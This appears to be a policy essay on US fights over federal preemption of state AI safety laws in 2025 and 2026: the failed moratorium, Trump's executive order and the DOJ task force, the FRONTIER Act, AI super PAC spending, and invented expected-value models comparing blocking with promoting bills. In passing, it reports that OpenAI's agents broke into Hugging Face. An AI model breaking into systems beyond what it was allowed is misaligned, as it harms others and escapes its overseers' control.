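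Money mattered less. Over the whole study, Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich groups tend to attract rich opponents. A defending side with far more resources than its opponents had a 94 percent chance of success after two years, compared with 76 percent for a poorly resourced one, and the advantage shrank by the fourth year. On 22 issues, rival groups of challengers wanted different changes and worked against one another, which almost never happened among defenders. Supporters of federal AI safety rules are similarly divided over state law.

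The 60 percent figure includes many proposals that died because nobody in government paid attention to them, without any effort from opponents, so it doesn't measure how often blocking succeeds. In the fight over state AI laws, the safety groups were defending existing policy against a change that the Trump administration wanted, so the 29 percent figure applies to them rather than the 88 percent figure. That estimate rests on only a dozen issues from around the turn of the century, but it suggests that they should have expected to lose.

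Amy McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) used interviews with several hundred lobbyists to compare lobbying for and against proposals in agriculture, energy, health and labor policy. McKay estimated that it took about 3.5 lobbyists in favor of a proposal to offset one against it. But the interviews date from around 1980, and lobbyists can choose which proposals to work on. If opponents join in mainly when a bill is already failing, their work will look more effective than it is.

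*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) uses share prices and prediction market odds to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the failed climate bill of 2009, then compares those stakes with the companies' lobbying spending. Lobbying was more effective per dollar for companies that expected losses than for those that expected gains. By the paper's estimate, lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. The estimate covers only one bill, assumes that investors judged the stakes correctly, and leaves out unions, environmental groups and privately held companies.

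In the climate fight, the advantage of blocking change went to companies defending their profits. It helped the AI industry's opponents in the fight over state AI laws because the industry was the side seeking change.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their party's reconciliation bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object, with little effect. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so one Republican switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

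In the Senate, Ted Cruz had to tie the moratorium to the federal budget to satisfy the Byrd rule. Under his first version, states that enforced their AI laws would have lost access to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet service. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium to a new $500 million fund instead. Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still put BEAD money at risk, which gave senators from rural states another reason to dislike the moratorium.

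Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked party leaders on June 27 to remove the moratorium from the bill. They supported the rest of it, so Republican senators could not dismiss them as opponents of the president. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media campaigned against the moratorium because many state AI laws protect minors. Musicians also had a stake, especially in Tennessee, which passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission.

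On June 29, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety advocates pointed out that companies could use that phrase to attack the laws the deal was supposed to save. Conservative activists, including Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, also pressed Blackburn to abandon the deal. She withdrew the next day, saying that the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives.

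All 47 Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, had already objected, and the sponsors gave up once Blackburn changed sides. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. AI safety groups had lobbied hard, but the senators who decided the outcome talked mostly about children, artists and the rights of their states.

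The effect of this victory depends on which version would otherwise have become law. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws after the vote. The House text would have barred them from enforcing those laws until 2035, while the last Senate text would have let California keep its law if it gave up a share of the $500 million.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said leaders were considering adding it to the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, and Trump publicly called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. This time opponents blocked it without a floor vote. Democratic negotiators objected, as did Hawley and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and 36 attorneys general signed another letter opposing it. Supporters had not settled on a federal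 standard to offer in exchange, so Democrats had no reason to agree. On December 2 Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out.

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a similar move by Bill Clinton, who used an executive order to put in place a provision on generic AIDS drugs for Africa after Congress dropped it from a trade bill. But Clinton was directing federal trade policy, which a president largely controls, and an executive order can't cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

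Trump therefore used indirect methods. He ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026, and states with laws on the list would lose access to broadband money left over after they had paid for new networks. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI rules, and asked his advisers for a bill to override state AI laws, which the order itself could not do.

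The funding threat depended on the Commerce Department's list, which the department had still not published in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Until the department publishes it, no state can know whether its laws will cost it money. A state that lost its share could sue, arguing that Congress created the broadband program and never made AI policy a condition of the grants.

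### What the task force has done

The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its first known target was a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued to stop the law, and the department asked to join the case in April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Colorado law was the only state AI law Trump's order had singled out. The law firm Proskauer thought the department's request was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

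The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Jenner & Block noted that the complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, although the supposed burden on interstate business was the main reason Trump had given for his order.

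California's frontier safety law, SB 53, has nothing to do with race or sex, so a victory in Colorado on these grounds would not have threatened it. To attack SB 53, the department would probably have to argue that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

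Colorado changed its law before any court ruled on the case. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but Polis had disliked parts of the original law from the start and legislators had already delayed it. Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening an AI law while under federal pressure, but that pressure was only one of several causes.

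On July 1 the FTC asked for public comment on its policy statement, which would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind the courts, though a company sued by a state could cite it in its defense.

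The department then supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. As of August, a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case was awkward for the administration because Trump had signed the federal Take It Down Act against such images a year earlier, and child-safety groups had been among the most effective opponents of the moratorium.

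In November the department folded the unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, named after Trump's instruction that agencies call AI "super intelligence". The larger group will also direct prosecutions of foreign states, gangs and companies that use AI for crime (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Lawsuits against states will have to compete with that work for lawyers and attention. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would win a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

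So far the order has produced lawsuits and uncertainty but has not displaced a frontier safety law. Illinois enacted one in July 2026, seven months after Trump signed the order. The order's effect on bills that state legislators softened in advance or never introduced is much harder to observe.

### The 2026 attempts in Congress

Each new preemption proposal has been narrower than the 2025 moratorium or has offered more in return.

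| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | None | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Cruz and Blackburn compromise | Most AI laws, for five years, in states that took the money | None | Blackburn withdrew, and the Senate removed the moratorium |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | Never settled | Never settled | House leaders dropped it |
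| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks and outside checks | Sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Developer rules on three subjects, with no end date | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| November 2026 | Trahan's summary of a revised version | Laws weaker than the federal one | Similar | Awaiting the new Congress |

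House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Consumer advocates also opposed it, and in July the sponsors replaced it with the narrower FRONTIER Act.

The largest concession came after the election. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary Trahan published on November 19 calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive. If the next version of the bill follows that summary, the FRONTIER Act will no longer set a ceiling on state protections, and its sponsors will have given up most of what the moratorium's supporters wanted. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state required faster incident reports but no audits, for example, a court could reasonably rule either way.

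The blockers deserve much of the credit for this movement, but the midterm results also changed the bargaining, and Democrats would have asked for better terms anyway. The narrowing also weakens the position of AI safety groups. The 2025 coalition held together because a blanket ban threatened all its members. The Cruz and Blackburn compromise tried to satisfy child-safety advocates and musicians, and the FRONTIER Act leaves alone the laws that matter most to parents, unions and privacy groups. Under the July text, the main state laws at risk were the frontier safety laws, whose defenders are the smallest part of the coalition. A future sponsor who revived that text might face far less resistance than Cruz did.

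Blocking also creates no duties. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year after the Senate removed the moratorium, no federal statute placed a safety duty on frontier developers. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). State attorneys general had been among the most persistent opponents of preemption, but many of them evidently don't think keeping state laws is enough.

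### The argument over a patchwork

Supporters of preemption argue that a company operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of AI rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and even bills that fail take companies some effort to track. According to Baker Botts, Trump's order rests on the premise that this patchwork holds back innovation more than a light national standard would, particularly at start-ups.

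The frontier laws are a poor example of the problem. Their heavier duties apply to almost no start-ups, and a large developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. The complaint is stronger against laws like Colorado's original act, which covered ordinary employers and lenders.

Costs could still grow. If ten states each required a yearly audit to their own standard, a developer would pay ten firms to examine the same safety framework. This could be solved without a ban on state law if states accepted one another's audits or Congress preempted only duplicate audits.

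A harder objection is that frontier safety is a national matter. A California law on training also affects a product used by Texans, who had no vote on it. States may also regulate badly because the economic costs fall unevenly. A state without AI companies can impose strict rules and let other states lose the jobs, while California has a reason to go easy on companies that pay much of its taxes. States also lack the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons.

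Most defenders of state laws accept some of this, as Bullock does. They reply that Congress can overrule California whenever it has the votes, and that removing a state rule before a federal one exists leaves no rule in place. Federal expertise is a reason to fund federal testing, which Congress can do without overriding state law. States have so far been more restrained than critics predict, since the governors of California and New York both refused to sign a ban on dangerous releases, though that could change after an accident.

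States can also try things that Congress won't. Illinois added audits to a law much like California's, and from 2028 it should become clear whether the auditors find anything useful. But states learn from one another only if somebody measures the results. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and it took effect less than a year ago.

These replies work best against a moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them. They are weaker against the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had its own audits, incident reports and emergency powers. Opponents of that bill's preemption had to argue that the federal duties were too weak, that a hostile administration would not enforce them, or that states should be free to go further.

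### Political money

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its other large donors.

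A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The safety side's money therefore also comes largely from the AI industry, and a critic could fairly ask whether the rules Anthropic supports would cost its rivals more.

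Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The best test of the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores, who lost. Sledge's count from federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what they spent in the primaries.

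Neither side got much for its money. The industry's spending helped defeat one candidate who campaigned on AI safety, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on it too. One race isn't enough to establish the effect of the spending, since candidates lose for many reasons, but the result fits the finding that resources predict little when both sides have them.

Leading the Future then became more careful. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest general election expense was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, in a bad year for the party. Voters also rejected AI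 data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may be a poor measure of what the money achieved. Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favored strict rules and reward those who did not. A committee like this can influence legislators it never targets if they decide an AI bill isn't worth the risk of a few million dollars in hostile advertising. Nobody can count the bills that such a threat prevents. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, about two and a half times what it spent against Bores.

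## What promoting bills achieves, and how it compares with blocking

The campaigns against the moratorium left states free to regulate AI, but blocking a bill can't place a safety duty on any developer. That requires writing a law and finding the votes to pass it. A bill can influence later laws even if it never passes, so promoting a federal reporting law may be worth an advocate's time even though it has perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of passing in 2027 or 2028.

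### What a bill can do without passing

When a bill fails to become law, other legislators can still use its text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the next year New York's legislature passed a bill much like it. Both bills covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and let developers write their own safety plans and choose their own safeguards (Salib 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*).

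Congress has borrowed in the same way. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The draft also absorbed several earlier bipartisan bills, including the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a long-pending measure to write the Commerce Department's AI testing office into law (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Copying also spreads faults. California's fixed threshold of 10^26 computing operations will probably become outdated, but it was copied into the federal draft and then into the FRONTIER Act.

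A draft also gives legislators something to sign on to. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he backed their first draft so that the group could develop a better bill.

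Publishing a draft lets critics find its problems before it becomes law. The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock thought judges would look at a law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft could have preempted a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply with the state law only by retraining their models.

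Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". Most state laws regulate products built on models, and a chatbot company can usually comply through filters, warnings and parental controls without retraining a model. Both readings were plausible, and courts might have taken years to choose between them. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, removes most of the doubt by naming three subjects on which it would preempt state law.

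Bills can also change what people argue about. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicted that the June draft might shape later debates even if its text changed greatly. By November, sponsors of the competing House proposals broadly agreed on safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and disagreed mainly about whether the federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from AI company staff probably did as much as the draft to produce that agreement.

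Finally, a bill can put members on record. In late 2025 Leicht expected that votes to override state AI laws would be used in attack ads, and mentioned that a person reportedly behind the pro-safety super PAC had compared such a vote to one for the Iraq War. Supporters of preemption can use the same method. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht suggested they might attach preemption to a child-safety bill, which few Democrats would want to oppose just before an election.

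Frontier safety bills have so far done little to show voters where members of Congress stand, because none has had a recorded floor vote. Members have sponsored bills, signed letters and objected to unanimous consent requests, but voters rarely notice these actions. A recorded vote can also backfire, because a senator who has defended a "no" vote during a campaign may find it harder to vote "yes" later.

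### What promotion costs

Promoting a bill costs money, and much of the money in AI politics has gone to elections. In the New York primary, safety donors spent heavily to support Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's frontier AI law, but he lost. An article on Encode's website reports that Bores came a close second in a field of five, and that the industry group Leading the Future was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else. If that prediction is right, the donors' spending may have given later sponsors some protection.

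Leicht, in *The Flood*, is less encouraging. Expensive contests between the two AI networks have led congressional leaders to advise members against taking any stand on AI, which makes sponsors harder to find. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Michael Beckel of Issue One, which works to reduce money's influence in politics, as saying that such spending "really helps shape who is at the table". Yet the networks' policies are closer than their advertising suggests. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both support some guardrails and differ most over preemption.

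Sponsors also use up political capital, and Trahan's main critics included people who wanted stricter AI rules. According to Leicht, Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against the June draft linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and none mentioned the draft's safety duties.

Leicht fears that other legislators will conclude that compromising on AI safety will bring them hostile ads from safety groups. The evidence is mixed. All six sponsors of the June draft also sponsored the July bill, and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of criticism, but nobody can count the members who decided not to join.

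The most serious risk of promoting a good bill is that it turns into a weak federal ceiling on state law. Suppose advocates spend a year building support for a bill with audits, emergency powers and preemption. In December the negotiators need one more vote, so they drop the audits and emergency powers but keep the preemption. The bill's original supporters no longer control the text, and some will vote for it anyway because they have promised their voters a law. Repealing the ceiling would then require a new bill, which would also need 60 votes in the Senate.

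States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so Bullock worries that broad preemption could lock in the rules of 2026 while models become more dangerous, even if the federal duties are good. Advocates can reduce this risk by writing the bill so that preemption ends whenever the federal duties do, and by saying early and publicly which cuts to the bill would make them oppose it.

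### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Most serious federal proposals of 2026 offer AI companies relief from state laws in exchange for accepting federal safety duties. In the fall of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball published a draft statute of this kind, which would have banned state laws on four subjects, including algorithmic pricing and discrimination. According to Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the ban would have ended after three years, while the federal transparency duties would have been permanent.

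Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* for a larger exchange, in which safety groups would accept preemption on some subjects besides frontier safety and the industry would accept more demanding duties for frontier developers. Leicht thinks these duties would have to include at least something like light testing before release, because safety groups would not risk their alliances for a federal copy of SB 53.

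Leicht's argument rests on a forecast that, as more people notice AI, politicians will respond to what worries voters most, such as jobs and children. Groups that campaign on those issues helped defeat the moratorium, but they have little reason to use their influence to push for rules against AI-made biological weapons. Safety advocates could try to add a frontier clause to a popular child safety bill, but that clause would have the fewest defenders, so a negotiator who needed to cut something would cut it first. An industry super PAC could also attack the clause without opposing the bill. Leicht therefore wants safety advocates and supporters of light regulation to make a deal while both still have influence.

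Much of the harm would fall on the safety groups' allies. Child-safety organizations and unions would lose state laws they value and get nothing in return. The safety groups could lose those allies and still not get a law, since an agreement between two lobbies does not bind Congress. Leicht accepts this danger and recommends private talks, with no public commitment until a law looks likely. That would limit the damage from a failed deal, but allies who discovered the talks might be angrier than if they had known from the start.

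Events in 2026 have not clearly supported Leicht's forecast. Leicht expected negotiators to drop frontier duties and keep workforce programs, but Obernolte and Trahan did the reverse when they cut down their draft. Leicht also doubted that warning shots would help frontier safety, but after the Hugging Face break-in, senators from both parties discussed a power to block releases. However, Congress has still passed nothing on the subject.

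The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, has set out four conditions for good preemption. Preemption should reach no further than the federal policy it accompanies, and it should cover narrow kinds of state law that legislators already understand. Congress should ban state rules without replacing them only if it has first decided that nobody should regulate that subject. Any ban should be short, perhaps two years, so Congress can learn and adjust.

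Bullock draws these conditions from the history of electricity regulation. Cities were the first to regulate electric power, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale interstate sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have sensibly drawn that line in the 1880s, when electricity first reached homes.

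A trade that met these conditions would replace state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same three subjects. Bullock calls this a very reasonable compromise and thinks most AI safety groups would support it or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a trade, though its preemption has no end date. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" and Leicht calling it worth going for.

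But narrow preemption gives companies little reason to make concessions, because the three state laws are so alike, and a two-year limit gives them even less. The conditions also assume that Congress will return to the subject every few years, each time getting a bill past every veto point again. Bullock acknowledges that polarization makes this step-by-step approach harder than it was in the last century.

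Others want a federal floor with no preemption. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law, decades into the internet age. Weinberg thinks AI changes too quickly for one legislature to handle, and that many states working at once will find problems a single regulator would miss. Under this proposal, Congress would set minimum rules on matters such as national security and existential risk, and states could go further. Weinberg calls the cost of following several state frontier laws "a rounding error" for the companies they cover.

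A floor is easy to defend on its merits but hard to pass, because it gives supporters of preemption nothing. Those supporters include the president, who has proposed a framework in which Congress would override state rules on developing AI models. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so a bill will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. Most Republicans who have worked on AI bills want a national standard.

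Two developments have improved the poor odds of a floor. The SAFE AI Act outline and Trahan's November summary both propose one, and the outline has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. OpenAI is lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements while supporting some state legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company might accept a floor if states agreed to recognize the federal audit, because it would then avoid paying for several audits.

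### How blocking raises the price of preemption

In the fall of 2025, some supporters of preempting state AI laws on the "tech right" asked why they should compromise when they had all the leverage (Leicht, *The Devil You Know*). By June 2026, a supporter of light regulation at the think tank TechFreedom had concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

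Repeatedly blocking preemption bills makes AI companies willing to accept costlier federal duties in exchange for preemption. Suppose that preemption is worth 10 to the companies, in invented units, and that they see a 50 percent chance of getting it next year without any duties attached. Waiting is then worth 5 to them, so they would accept duties that cost them up to 5 in exchange for preemption now. If blocking cuts that chance to 10 percent, waiting is worth only 1, and they would accept duties that cost up to 9. Blocking therefore also helps people who want a deal.

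The offers have moved as this reasoning predicts. The House moratorium came with no federal duties. Obernolte supported it in 2025 and a year later sponsored a bill requiring yearly audits. Stan reported that by September 2026 the Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and that Senator Amy Klobuchar insisted any agreement make developers work with government experts to test their models. Mythos, the break-in and the approaching election also contributed, so blocking can account for only part of the change.

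Bullock argues that a moratorium on state AI regulation would have given Congress less political reason to trade preemption for federal policy, because the people who want preemption would already have had it.

In *The Flood*, Leicht points out that the coalition against the moratorium stretched from Democratic Party loyalists to right-wing populists. It could agree to stop a bill, but most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow frontier rules. The safety groups can use the coalition's strength to demand better terms, but their allies may reject every offer.

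### Who gains from waiting

Democrats gained the most. Early in 2026, Leicht predicted that they could get any law then available in the next Congress, on better terms and with more credit. The November elections did strengthen their bargaining position. Supporters of preemption lost ground over the same period, though the companies gained more time without federal duties.

Safety advocates did not gain in the same way. Leicht warned in 2025 that setbacks for their opponents did not necessarily improve their own position, because delay prevents bad laws but does not produce good ones. Safety advocates did receive better offers in 2026, but those offers protect people only if they become law.

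The case for waiting depends on how soon dangerous AI systems might arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advocates can get a flawed law now that is worth 40, after subtracting the value of the state laws it would displace. If they refuse, they have a 50 percent chance of getting a law worth 100 in two years. If there is no chance of a disaster before then, waiting is worth 50 and is the better choice. If there is a 30 percent chance, waiting is worth 35 and the flawed law is better. The two options are equal when the chance of a disaster is 20 percent.

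Waiting also risks missing the best time to pass a law. Leicht expected a brief opening after the midterms that would start to close in late 2027, when presidential candidates begin competing to stand out on AI and have less reason to settle the issue. The estimates given earlier put the better chance after January 2029. Advocates who turn down an acceptable bill in 2027 should therefore expect to wait at least two years.

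### Comparing the two by expected value

A campaign's value is the change it makes in a law's odds, multiplied by the law's value. This comparison uses invented numbers, on a scale where a good, lasting federal law is worth 100.

Suppose a harmful preemption law has a 30 percent chance of passing, and a blocking campaign cuts this to 15 percent. If the law would do 40 units of harm, the 15-point reduction prevents an expected 6 units.

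Suppose a promotion campaign raises the chance of a good law from 5 to 8 percent, and such a law has a 60 percent chance of lasting. Promotion is then worth 3 percent × 100 × 60 percent, or 1.8, so blocking is worth more than three times as much in an ordinary year.

During a policy window, promotion might raise the chance of a good law from 20 to 35 percent, an increase worth 9. Promotion is worth as much as blocking if it adds 10 percentage points to a good law's chances. The table shows how the results change when one assumption varies at a time.

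| Assumption changed | Blocking | Promotion, ordinary year | Promotion, window | Rise in odds needed to match blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.8 | 9 | 10 points |
| Losing state laws costs 12 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9 | 3 points |
| Blocking cuts the harmful law's chance from 10% to 5% | 2 | 1.8 | 9 | 3.3 points |
| Even odds that dangerous systems arrive before new laws can help | 3.75 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 12.5 points |
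| A good law has a 90% chance of lasting | 6 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 6.7 points |
| Promotion raises the harmful law's chance by 3 points | 6 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 12 points |

A 10-point rise would be a large effect for one campaign. By one estimate, all the lobbying on the 2009 climate bill, for and against, changed its chance of passing by 13 percentage points. This suggests that the 15-point effect assumed for blocking is also optimistic.

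The third row probably describes 2027 better than the first. A bare moratorium has little chance in a Congress that Democrats control, so blockers have less to prevent, and promoting and blocking are worth about the same even in an ordinary year. Blocking would become more valuable again if Republicans won back a chamber, or if a weak ceiling reached the final negotiations over a must-pass bill.

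### How much state laws reduce risk

The value of blocking depends on how much the state laws it protects accomplish, and the existing laws have clear limits. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general description of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency with power to license auditors and set minimum standards could improve on both laws.

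Much of the value at stake lies in laws that states have not passed yet. Bullock considers these the more important loss, because legislators from 2027 to 2029 may pass measures that were politically unrealistic in 2026. A ten-year ban would remove nearly all of this value, while a three-year ban on a few subjects would remove much less. The loss of 40 therefore fits something like the 2025 moratorium, and a figure closer to 12 may fit a narrow trade.

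### How soon dangerous systems arrive

Short timelines reduce the value of any law that does not exist yet. Salib called four years "an eternity in the world of AI", about as long as language models took to go from useless curiosities to elite programmers. In the fourth row of the table, existing state laws are assumed to account for 10 of the 40 and future state laws for the other 30, and the value of every future law, state or federal, is halved. Both strategies lose value, but their ranking does not change.

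Timing matters more when advocates choose between a flawed bill now and a better one later. Timing also favors whichever government can act first, which in practice has been the states. But if the danger is only a year or two away, neither strategy is likely to produce new rules in time, and advocates might do more good by improving how officials and companies use their existing powers.

### Whether the two compete for staff and allies

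If blocking and promotion drew on separate resources, advocates could do both, and the results would total about 7.8 in an ordinary year and 15 in a window. In practice, the two rely on some of the same people. For example, a speaker biography on Encode's site credits Nathan Calvin, the advocacy group's general counsel, with a central part in SB 53 and describes his work on New York's RAISE Act and against federal preemption.

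Suppose a group with a fixed staff gets 70 percent of each campaign's effect when it splits its time evenly between promoting and blocking. In an ordinary year the split is worth about 5.5, slightly less than the 6 from blocking alone. In a window it is worth 10.5, more than the 9 from promotion alone. A small group should therefore concentrate on blocking in ordinary years and divide its effort when a window opens.

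Encode doesn't accept that it must choose between promoting bills and blocking them. Qureshi quotes its founder, Sneha Revanur, as saying, "If you do everything, you will win." Its coalition includes socially conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Skills carry over between the two kinds of work, since someone who has fought one preemption clause knows where to look for weaknesses in the next. Calvin was among the critics of the June draft who welcomed the July bill as a step in the right direction.

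Allies are harder to share between promoting and blocking, because a group that offers to trade away state laws may lose the partners who help it block. Leicht proposes having more organizations, so that some can negotiate while others refuse. This may soon be affordable, since Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public. Experienced people whom congressional offices trust would still be scarce.

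### Whether a flawed law is better than none

Writing about New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, Salib argued that advocates should take an imperfect bill when the likely alternative is no law. The argument was strong because neither Congress nor any state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk at the time, so the bill would not have replaced an existing one.

By the end of 2026, having no federal law means leaving three state laws in force. A weak federal floor would still pass Salib's test, because it adds duties and removes none, but a weak federal ceiling might fail. For example, if the ceiling's duties are worth 25 and it displaces state laws worth 40, the country is worse off by 15. Bullock reached a similar verdict on the June draft, calling it the best federal framework yet proposed but still a net loss because of its preemption clause.

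Federal inaction also leaves the president free to handle serious AI risks case by case, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock considers the legal basis questionable and objects that Anthropic got no due process. The risk of such actions makes a flawed federal law more attractive than a comparison with the state laws alone would suggest.

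How well a federal law worked would still depend on who enforced it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would administer the FRONTIER Act, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thinks a statute could be useful even under a reluctant secretary, because its powers would be available when the politics changed.

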